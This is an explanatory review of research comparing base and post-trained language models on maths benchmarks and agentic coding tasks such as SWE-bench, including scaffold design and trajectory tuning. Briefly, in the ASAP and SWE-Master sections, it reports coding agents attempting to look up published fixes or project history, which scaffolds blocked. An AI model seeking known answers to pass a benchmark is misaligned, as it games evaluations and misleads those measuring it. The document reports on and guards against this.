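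| SmolLM3 3B | about 6 gigabytes | 58.4 |

The 545-byte program is almost certainly a prompt, since prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths. In school mathematics, it brought the 32-billion-parameter model within about six points of the best score from any method, including tuning, which is a strong result for prompting.

SmolLM3 is different. Its best score used six gigabytes, about the size of all its weights, so it came from tuning the whole model. A change that large is hard to call superficial, although a shorter program that the researchers didn't find might score as well.

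Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used the measure to respond to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which had trained only a model's output layer and concluded that GSM8K requires more than superficial knowledge. They found that training only the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the method's failure on GSM8K doesn't show that the task needs a lot of added information.

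Post-training greatly reduced the length of program needed to reach a good GSM8K score. As a base model, OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits added almost nothing to the score. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. With random weights in place of pretrained ones, OLMo 3 7B scored at most 1.1%, so good scores still depended on pretraining.

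Supervised tuning can't account for the whole effect. The base models come from the end of the first training stage, so the finished models also went through mid-training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. OLMo 3's post-training also included reinforcement learning. As the researchers note, the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

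### Why both results can be right

Raghavendra and colleagues measure how many examples it takes before accuracy stops rising, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits are needed to reach a particular score. A large increase in examples can be tiny in bits compared with pretraining. The full GSM8K training data comes to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes, while OLMo 3 7B's pretraining used about 24 terabytes. Going from 100 to 7,500 examples can therefore raise Llama-3-8B's accuracy from about 36% to 62% while adding almost no data relative to pretraining.

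The two papers' claims about high scores also conflict less than their titles suggest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition because a very high score may take far more information than a good one. They couldn't get OLMo 3 32B much above 78.4% even with their longest programs, and they suggest saturating the task might take considerably more information.

A short program doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. The rule for carrying digits in addition fits in a paragraph, but it lets a child do sums they couldn't do before. A long program also doesn't prove that tuning taught much mathematics, because full-model tuning stores every weight, whether or not it changed in a useful way.

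A few examples are enough to teach a model the form of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal tuning taught OLMo 2 1B this form, and that later reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

### Do base models beat tuned ones on GSM8K?

Researchers often test base and tuned models on different problems, which makes direct comparisons less common. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), for example, tests base models on GSM8K and MATH with worked examples in the prompt, and post-trained models on harder tests such as AIME.

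Munjal and colleagues did compare base models directly with their tuned versions, and their results seem to contradict everything above. Without worked examples in the prompt, most of the base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K, by as much as 32.67 points in pass@20, the share of problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts.

| Model | No examples: base | No examples: tuned | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: tuned |
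|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The scores without examples in the prompt can't be a fair measure of mathematical ability. The tuned Kimi K2 solved 67.6% of these school problems, while the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model more than a thousand times smaller, solved 84.8%. With eight examples, Kimi K2 reached 95.8%.

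The test sampled answers from the base and tuned models in very different ways. For each problem, the base model started an answer with each of its 20 most likely first tokens and continued greedily, which gave 20 different answers. The tuned model produced 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first becomes about 3,300 times as likely as the second. The 20 samples will therefore be nearly identical.

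Pass@20 is higher when a model's answers vary. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, or 99.9%. If all 20 attempts repeat the same answer, the chance stays at 30%. The base models' answers weren't fully independent, so their advantage was smaller than in this example, but the tuned models' answers were so similar that 20 attempts helped little more than one.

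The output rules differed too. The tuned models had to return a JSON object with their reasoning in one field and the answer in another. The base models wrote freely, and a small helper model extracted the first final answer and ignored any text after it, so the base models were not penalized for continuing past the answer. Lee and colleagues found that a request for JSON can by itself lower a tuned model's accuracy.

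Answer extraction errors alone can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) includes a GSM8K response that gives the right answer, 91, but also mentions 10 in its final sentence. The scorer took the last number and marked the response wrong. Asking the model to highlight its answer at the end fixed the problem.

Munjal and colleagues acknowledge the difference in sampling and leave a comparison with identical methods to future work. Their results don't show how much each difference contributed. However, the large gaps nearly disappeared when the prompt included eight examples, which suggests the tuned models' main problem was the form of their output. With examples, the tuned Kimi K2 came within about two points of its base model, even though the base model had 20 varied attempts. This fits the usual view that tuning makes a single answer more reliable.

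The results on the 500 MATH problems depend on the grading program. On Qwen3-14B, the standard grader put the base model 10.8 points ahead of the tuned model, while a second grader, Math-Verify, put it 0.8 points ahead. Both programs make mistakes. Math-Verify failed to match two ways of typesetting 1/4, and both programs rejected the answer "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets. Grading errors can't explain the much larger gap on Llama-3-3B, where the tuned model scored 67.2% and the base model 29.0% with the standard grader, or 64.2% and 33.6% with Math-Verify. Since the sampling favored base models, this is good evidence that post-training helps a small model with harder mathematics.

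Two further tests add little to the case for base models. On MATH problems altered so that a memorized solution fails, the tuned Kimi K2's score fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. But the published scores on these problems cover only tuned models, so they don't show that base models would have lost less accuracy. On a set of medical calculations, most base models scored higher than tuned models, but under the same unequal conditions. Two of the base models also have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

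*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) has a simpler comparison on GSM8K. Gemma-2-9B's base model solved 50% of the problems with no examples and 76% with three, while Google's tuned version solved 86.5%, so three examples closed about 70% of the gap. In PostTrainBench, the gap was much wider for smaller base models, even with the better prompt.

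## Can a base model be prompted to work as an agent?

Some recent base models can work as agents if the surrounding program suits them. The best fixed between a third and two-fifths of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. In a set-up that suited them less, five out of six base models fixed none. Tuned models still do much better, partly because base models often end a run without changing any code, or leave a faulty fix unchanged after a test has failed.

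### The agent loop

Researchers call the program around an agent's model a scaffold. On a SWE-bench task, the scaffold puts the bug report into the prompt and then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a short thought and one action, such as a shell command that searches the code.
2. The scaffold finds the action in the model's output and runs it in a sandbox.
3. The scaffold adds the result, called an observation, to the end of the prompt.
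4. The model continues from the longer prompt with its next thought and action.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a step limit. A test suite then checks the patch, which is all the code changes together. An agent has to produce an exact format, as in a single function call, but dozens of times in a row, and a poor early action affects everything after it.

Researchers ran a base model through this loop a year before Lin and colleagues listed agents as an exception. The prompt in *ReAct* (2022) contained worked examples of thoughts, actions and observations from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The best trial completed 71% of the games and the worst 48%. According to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), the 71% score came from PaLM-540B, a Google model without instruction tuning.

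ALFWorld is a forgiving test, though. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the good scores to how closely the examples resemble the task, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could disrupt the method. The game has only a few kinds of chore, so it is possible to provide examples that closely match the task, but this is usually not possible for a bug in an unfamiliar project. Smaller models struggled even with the game. *Towards Autonomous Agents* compared eight of them under the same kind of prompt, and the tuned Gemma-2-9B did best with 40%, ahead of its base version.

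Later work on base models tended to avoid the full agent loop. *APTBench* (2025) uses fixed questions that suit a base model instead of live tasks, on the grounds that base models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn work. In October 2026 two groups tested base models in the full loop again and got very different results.

### Starting from the task statement alone

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tests six base models on SWE-bench Verified with only the task statement to start from. The table gives their pass@1 in percent, next to the score of each model's post-trained version.

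| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Programming ability can't explain this pattern, because the only base model that solved anything ranks fourth after post-training. Yu and colleagues think it was probably more familiar with text in the format of agent runs. The model card for a smaller base model in the same series provides some support for this. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, had already trained the control tokens of its chat template in that "pre-trained only" model to make later tuning more efficient.

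Training on agent data in general isn't enough, however. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding such data during mid-training, but both DeepSeek base models still scored zero. They may have learned a different format from the one NVIDIA's scaffold uses.

In a related NVIDIA experiment, researchers turned each agent run into a plain transcript with labelled speakers, ended it with the label for a tool call, and let the base model continue. One model wrote prose instead of a tool call 47.9% of the time, and in 56% of those cases it invented a tool result or a new message from the user. When the researchers added a line telling the model to make exactly one edit, 79% of the outputs that still contained no readable action just repeated that line.

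Prefilling, in which the program writes the first characters of the action and the model continues from there, worked better. In a trial on eight tasks, it raised the share of outputs with a readable action from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Some other failures occurred because the token limit was too low. With a limit of 512 tokens per step, 95% of outputs were cut off in the middle of a command. Asking for a short plan before each action made results worse, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue.

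A score of zero can also come from a server failure, so on its own it is weak evidence of what a model can do. An overloaded server once returned empty answers to NVIDIA's scaffold, which recorded them as failed attempts. The model scored zero, then 34.7% on a clean rerun. The group has since added safeguards against this.

### Finishing a fix that another model began

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a base model can write the fix once a capable agent has prepared the ground. They took successful runs by leading tuned models, replayed them, and ran the project's tests after steps that changed the code. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

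$$T^* = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of steps that change code, $P_{\le T}$ is the patch after step $T$, and $V$ is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent reads files for eight steps, makes an unsuccessful edit at step 9 and a successful one at step 12. The decisive step is 12, so the base model receives steps 1 to 11 as context and has up to three steps of its own to finish the task.

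From this position, models that had solved nothing did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model solved 68% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in eight attempts, and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. Even Nemotron-3-Nano solved 18% and 36%. With eight attempts, the six models ranked in the same order as their post-trained scores, with Qwen fourth.

The base models therefore had much of the programming ability they needed, but the task statement alone did not get them to use it. However, the borrowed steps include finding the right file and sometimes half of the fix. On DeepSWE, a set of longer, newly written tasks, the same DeepSeek model reached 46% in 32 attempts and Nemotron-3-Nano reached 2.5%.

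Two cheaper probes look at the same step without running the base model as an agent. One measures how probable the base model finds the successful action $y^*$, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in S} \log_2 p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $S$ is the positions of the action's tokens and $|B|$ is its length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable, and a lower value is better. On one set of runs, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.149 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 0.092. The other probe is a multiple-choice question with the successful edit and three edits that failed the tests. The best base model chose correctly 59% of the time on SWE-bench Verified material, against 25% for guessing.

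Across ten base models, rankings from these probes on DeepSWE material agreed closely with the ranking after post-training (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). The correlation for HumanEval was −0.39, so scores on short functions, which made up much of the evidence on coding, are a poor guide to agent work. Agreement improved when the researchers excluded the tool call's punctuation and field names from the probability score. A base model's trouble formatting actions seems to have little bearing on how good an agent it can become. However, ten models from different laboratories are a small sample, and an accurate ranking doesn't mean post-training adds little.

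### ASAP: changing the scaffold to suit the model

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University started from the view that a base model continues text and shouldn't have to imitate a chat assistant. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), uses no chat template or system prompt and makes three changes to existing scaffolds.

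In the text-continuation format, the whole run is one growing document, similar to the technical notes and shell logs in pretraining data. Each step begins with a Markdown heading, under which the model writes its thoughts as free text. The command follows inside one pair of XML tags, and the result goes inside another. The scaffold stops generation as soon as the model closes the command's tag, so the model can't invent the result.

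For each task, the researchers began the document with the first three steps of a run by a tuned model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). These steps typically list the project's files or open one that looks relevant. They show the base model the pattern to follow, and they also give it some help with the task. The researchers checked that the steps didn't reveal the solution, and used only three because longer openings sometimes contained parts of the fix. Every base model received the same opening for a given task.

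The scaffold gives a model one hint for each kind of structural failure and ends the run if the same kind happens again. If a model submits before editing anything, as some base models do, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a note that at least one source file needs an edit. If a model repeats the same action without progress, the scaffold suppresses the repeat and suggests a different approach.

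Qin and colleagues ran each of six base models eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 30 steps. They used adapted versions of two common scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The "all eight" columns count the tasks that a model solved in every run.

| Base model | SWE-agent: pass@1, % | pass@8, % | All eight | OpenHands: pass@1, % | pass@8, % | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
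| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 70 |

No model scored zero. The method also worked outside bug fixing, with pass@1 between 12.5% and 26.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and between 14.6% and 29.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. The base models therefore worked as agents without a URIAL-style instruction-following prompt.

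Prompted base models are not reliable agents. MiMo-V2.5 solved 297 of the 500 tasks at least once with SWE-agent, but it solved only 82 on every attempt. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 121 at least once, but none of them on every attempt.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored more than four times as high with SWE-agent as the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is similar in size. Even the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did far better than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Something in Qwen3.5's pretraining must have helped a great deal, and agent data is an obvious candidate.

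### JSON against plain text

Format mattered more than almost anything else. Qin and colleagues changed only how the document represents thoughts, commands and results, and tested each version on 100 of the tasks with three runs each. The figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown only | 21.67 | 30.67 |
| XML only | 27.00 | 38.00 |
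| Markdown with XML | 33.00 | 42.00 |

With the same weights and the same tasks, the Qwen model solved over seven times as many with Markdown and XML as with JSON. JSON is particularly awkward for code because the model has to escape every line break and quotation mark inside a string. Between XML tags, it can write the code as it would appear in a file. Markdown alone marks the command's boundaries less clearly, which probably explains why adding the tags helped.

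Anyone who tested this base model only with JSON would have concluded that it can hardly work as an agent. Grammar-constrained decoding might recover some of the score lost with JSON, but changing the format is simpler. The required format may also be part of the reason function-calling scores in PostTrainBench are near zero.

It is less clear that notation caused NVIDIA's five zeros. In NVIDIA's follow-up test on SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model wrote its commands in a marked block of text instead of JSON.

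### How much do the opening steps contribute?

The opening steps are the main weakness in any claim that ASAP works by prompting alone. Unlike URIAL's fixed examples, these steps are specific to each task, so someone must first run a tuned model on the bug and could simply let that model finish. ASAP is therefore of no practical use for avoiding tuned models, and Qin and colleagues present it as a way to measure base models during pretraining.

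On the same 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 24.0% with no borrowed opening steps, 27.7% with one and 33.0% with three. MiMo-V2.5 scored 28.0%, 32.0% and 42.0%. Three borrowed steps therefore raised the scores by 9 and 14 points, but both models solved about a quarter of the tasks without any. Using opening steps from a different tuned model changed the scores by three points at most.

Without opening steps, the Qwen model scored 24.0%, close to the 20.2% that NVIDIA measured for the same model from the task statement alone. The samples and scaffolds differ, but the two groups' results roughly agree for this model, the only one both tested. Nobody has published ASAP results for the DeepSeek and Nemotron base models, so it is unknown whether an easier format and a few opening steps would raise their scores above zero. Yu and colleagues write that base models typically score zero from start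 to finish, even with very many attempts. That claim is too strong, since all six models in the other study solved at least 14% of the tasks within eight attempts.

Looking up published fixes online doesn't explain the ASAP scores. The researchers searched the records of 24,000 runs and found that only 0.6% tried to reach the network and 17 runs appeared to seek a known solution. Memorization is a more serious concern, because the contamination of SWE-bench Verified could help both base and tuned models.

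### What base models still do badly

Qin and colleagues compared the recorded behaviour of two base models with that of their post-trained versions. All figures are percentages.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
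| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Changed exactly the right files | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

The base models already took most of the steps a programmer takes. They usually ran tests and, more often than not, made a valid edit. The large differences from the tuned versions came later in the run. After a failed test, both base models made a valid new edit in less than a third of cases, about half as often as the tuned versions. Few of their runs ended with an explicit submission, and MiMo's base model produced no patch at all in over a third of its runs.

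By a rough calculation, empty patches account for just over half of the 36-point gap between MiMo's base and tuned versions. The base model wrote a patch in 65.3% of runs and solved the task in 37.7%, so about 58% of its patches worked. If it had written patches as often as the tuned version and they had been equally good, it would have solved about 57% of tasks. For Qwen, whose gap is smaller, empty patches account for only about a quarter of it. The rest of each gap comes from the tuned version's better patches. Both estimates of the effect of empty patches are probably too high, because the tasks on which a model wrote no patch were presumably harder than average.

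The two base models also had different weaknesses. In a closer analysis of 300 runs per model, 63% of MiMo's non-empty patches were correct, compared with 44% of Qwen's. MiMo tended to keep exploring the code and repeat its searches. Qwen started editing sooner, but its failed patches were larger, more often broke working code, and sometimes changed no product code. A single fixed prompt would have trouble correcting both faults, because advice to act sooner would help MiMo but harm Qwen.

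These comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models ran under ASAP with its borrowed openings and the tuned models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold. The limit of 30 steps may also account for some of the missing submissions, since a run that reaches the limit ends without one. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) allows 200 turns per task when it tests tuned models on the same benchmark. The set-up matters a lot for tuned models too. The post-trained Qwen model that solved 49.4% of the tasks here scores 69.2% in NVIDIA's table.

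Nor does post-training mean supervised tuning alone. When Qin and colleagues tuned the Qwen base model themselves on 70,000 examples, it reached only 37.5%.

### Instruction data and agent data during pretraining

Tencent's group also followed one of its own models through five stages of training before post-training, which makes it possible to see which kinds of data came before which improvements. The first stage used general text. The second added questions with answers and instruction-following data, but no agent trajectories. The third introduced data resembling agent trajectories and also lengthened the training context from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last two stages continued with trajectories and longer contexts.

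Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, and the share of steps that the scaffold could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%. This is close to the effect of instruction tuning on format, although the developers still call the model a base model. The model was still not a good agent, as only 36% of runs produced a patch that the scaffold could apply and 10.15% solved the task.

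In the third stage, usable patches rose to 64% and solved tasks to 27.30%, while tool calls were formatted about as well as before. The model edited code and ran tests more often, and got stuck in loops less often. The two remaining stages raised solved tasks only to 30.65%.

The trajectories and the longer context were introduced together, so either or both could explain the improvement. The second-stage model had trained on about 8,000 tokens at a time, and an agent run can easily exceed that. The researchers extended its context for the test with a standard technique, which may not work as well as training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives some separate evidence that the data helps. An early version of that model, trained for difficult reasoning but without tool-use data, did much worse on most agent tests than a Qwen base model after the same tuning. Adding tool-use data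 to pretraining substantially narrowed the gap.

The base models that work best as agents have probably already been trained on similar tasks, so prompting may not fully explain their scores.

### Errors over 30 steps

Errors compound over an agent's steps as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If they are again independent and always fatal, a model that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At the first-stage model's rate of valid tool calls, a run of 30 steps with one call per step stays free of invalid calls with probability

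$$0.7978^{30} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. At the second-stage rate it is

$$0.9706^{30} \approx 0.41$$

or 41%. An improvement of 17 points per call makes a clean run several hundred times as likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

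For a success rate of one half, this gives about 3 steps at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one.

The assumptions are too harsh in one respect, because an invalid call usually uses up a step rather than ending the run. The scaffold returns an error message and the model can try again. Tencent's results confirm this. The first-stage model's success rate rose by 2.23 points in the last third of that stage, so it must have ended at 2.23% or more. That minimum is about 20 times the share of clean runs that the formula predicts for 30 steps, though runs shorter than 30 steps account for some of the difference.

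Errors aren't independent either. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo edited files with a checker that reported badly formed edits. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Part of the drop may be because the edits that failed were harder. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, likewise found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors.

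Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn almost always right. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too.

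They suggest that next-token prediction is the cause, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. If so, base models should be at least as vulnerable, because they have had little other training. ASAP's rule on repeated actions deals with an extreme case of the same problem, in which the most likely next command is the one that just failed.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. It may also matter that the program removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt. A scaffold can similarly cut earlier history without any training, and this reduced the effect in models that answered directly. An agent fixing a bug can cut less, because its history also contains the files it has read and the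 test results it needs.

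## What does training on agent trajectories add?

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's thoughts, actions and results on one task. Training on successful trajectories raised one coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 57.8%. Part of such a gain depends on the scaffold that produced the trajectories. In a different scaffold, models kept about half of the gain in the best-controlled test and lost nearly all of it in some others.

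### Lumos, the evidence from 2023

Lin and colleagues based their exception for agents on Lumos, a system that four of them had helped to build. Most agents at the time were GPT models with a long prompt. Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) wanted open models to do the same work, and in *Agent Lumos* they divided it among three modules. The planning module, a tuned copy of Llama 2, writes the next subgoal in plain English. The grounding module, a separately tuned copy, turns the subgoal into tool calls. The execution module is an ordinary program that runs the calls and returns the results.

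In one example, the user shows a photo and asks which country the device in a woman's hand comes from. The planning module first requests the device's brand. The grounding module writes a call to a tool that answers questions about images, and the tool returns "Nintendo". The planning module then requests the country Nintendo comes from.

Yin and colleagues collected datasets that already had correct solutions or recorded actions. They had GPT-4 rewrite those solutions and actions as subgoals and tool calls, which gave about 55,000 training examples for each module. GPT-4 could not simply demonstrate such tasks itself, because it got only about 20% of the steps right on Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks.

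The 7-billion-parameter Lumos got 27.6% of Mind2Web steps right, against 22.6% for prompted GPT-4, but Lumos had trained on Mind2Web's training set. A fairer test kept the data and the Llama-2-7B base model the same and changed only the form of the training. The scores are percentages, and the last two columns are question-answering tests.

| Form of training | Mind2Web | GSM8K | StrategyQA | HotpotQA |
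|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions in words, no tools | – | 40.4 | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| One module plans and acts | 25.3 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 39.6 |
| Separate modules, one step at a time | 27.6 | 47.1 | 65.7 | 45.9 |

Separate modules added about 2 to 6 points. Tools made a much bigger difference on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but GPT-3.5 was the tool that answered the individual questions. When Llama-2-7B replaced it, the score fell from 45.9% to 37.3%.

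Training on several kinds of task seemed to help with new ones. On WebShop, a simulated online shop that was not in the training data, a 13-billion-parameter version of Lumos scored 50.3 after training on all four task types, compared with 43.8 to 47.3 after training on a single type. Its prompt included two or three WebShop examples.

Like WizardCoder, Lumos leaves the base model with a carefully designed prompt out of its main comparisons. The open models it beat were mostly tuned chat models. Lumos is therefore evidence that agent tuning worked in 2023, but only weak evidence that it was necessary. Converting old solutions into training data also avoided relying on weak teacher models, whereas current models solve enough tasks to supply complete trajectories themselves.

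### How trajectory tuning works now

For coding agents, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect old bug reports from public projects, together with tests that a correct fix must pass, and put each project in a sandbox.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts each task several times in a scaffold, which records everything.
3. A program runs the tests on each final patch, and the researchers usually keep only the trajectories that passed.
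4. The student model trains on these trajectories with the usual next-token loss, but only the teacher's thoughts and actions count.

In the masked loss for instruction tuning, $m_j$ is 1 for the teacher's tokens and 0 for the task description and all tool output. Suppose the teacher runs a test suite that returns a 300-line log. The student is trained to write the short command but not to predict the log, since the scaffold supplies the real output when the agent is in use. The log stays in the student's context, so the student can still learn what to do after seeing one.

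Masking tool output from the training loss can greatly affect a model's performance. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an NVIDIA study, trained one model with tool output in the loss and another without it, then gave both the same supervised tuning. The first scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and the second scored 37.8%. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy output takes capacity away from learning actions. They tested this in mid-training and with an early version of their tuning recipe, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Some other groups train on tool output to teach a model how its environment reacts.

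### SWE-Master, a worked case

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in unusual detail. Its main starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which had reached 92.7% on HumanEval. Ordinary instruction tuning had made this model very good at writing short functions, but as an agent on SWE-bench Verified it solved only 6.2% of the tasks.

The teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task between 3 and 12 times. They could run shell commands, edit files and submit a patch. The scaffold blocked two commands that show a project's history, since an agent could use them to look up the real fix. The teachers produced 52,845 successful trajectories, and the researchers then removed three groups:

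- trajectories longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns
- trajectories with commands that the scaffold could not parse
- trajectories for tasks that the teachers solved on every attempt.

The difficulty filter also dropped tasks that the teachers never solved, but those had no successful trajectories to remove, so in practice it removed easy material. The tuned model scored 57.8% with the filter, compared with 54.2% when trained on a random selection of successful trajectories.

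The final set had 12,567 trajectories. Song and colleagues report about 60,000 training instances, probably because they count each trajectory once for each of the five passes through the data. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data and began to level off at about 48,000 instances. The model also needed fewer turns per task, about 94 instead of 115.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, % |
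|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2 |
| After supervised tuning | 57.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4 |

Supervised tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. However, the starting score of 6.2% comes from a different scaffold, which nobody adapted to the untuned model. Qin and colleagues' experiments with output formats suggest that a better-matched scaffold could have raised that score considerably, although hardly to 57.8%.

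Other projects tuned the same starting model on their own trajectories and scored between 20.6% and 57.6%. Their scaffolds also differed, but the range is wide enough to suggest that the content of the trajectories matters a lot. If tuning only taught the model to format its actions, the datasets should have worked about equally well.

Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs reached a limit without submitting anything, a weakness that untuned base models share. This often happened because the model kept writing and revising tests. In 24.3% of these runs, the code already contained a working fix. Song and colleagues had the program submit the code automatically when a run reached a limit, and gave a successful fix half the normal reward.

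SWE-Master started from an instruction-tuned model, so it shows that an assistant needed this training, but not whether a pretrained model would. daVinci-Dev started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base and reached 56.1% after mid-training and supervised tuning, so a model doesn't have to become a chat assistant before becoming an agent.

### Failed attempts and very small datasets

Discarding failures wastes a lot of work, because an agent may find the right file and reproduce the bug before it makes a bad edit. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, kept 32,536 failed trajectories alongside 74,649 successful ones. They showed the teacher each failed run and its result, and asked it to estimate the chance of success, $V(s_t)$, at various points. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate:

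$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The student trains only on stretches of a failed run where $c_t$ is at least 0.05. For example, if the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.35 when the agent finds the file and to 0.5 when it reproduces the bug, then falls to 0.1 after the edit, the loss includes only the first two actions. The estimates rose and then fell in 98.9% of failed runs. This pattern is a little suspicious because the teacher knew in advance that each run would fail.

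With this data, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking rose from 22.0% to 62.1% on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. In mini-swe-agent, a much simpler scaffold, it reached 64.3%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 67.5%. This model was also already post-trained, and it is newer than the one SWE-Master used.

Peng and colleagues also trained a web agent with 4 billion parameters that reads pages as images. They first trained it on only about 400 teacher trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on some 2,200 tasks. It completed 74.1% of the tasks on WebVoyager, 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 64.0% on DeepShop, which all involve browsing or shopping on websites. It clearly beat its teacher, which had 235 billion parameters. A model trained only to imitate its teacher would be unlikely to do that, and the researchers credit reinforcement learning. A few hundred trajectories may be enough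 to get a web agent started, but these scores don't show how well it would perform without reinforcement learning.

### Why agent data is moving into mid-training

Developers increasingly teach part of this before supervised tuning begins. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, agent data suits neither pretraining nor supervised tuning well. Pretraining usually handles 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, while a repository or a long agent run can contain tens or hundreds of thousands. Pretraining also normally includes every token in the loss, which is a problem for tool output. Supervised tuning can mask that output, but a very long tuning stage may reduce what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

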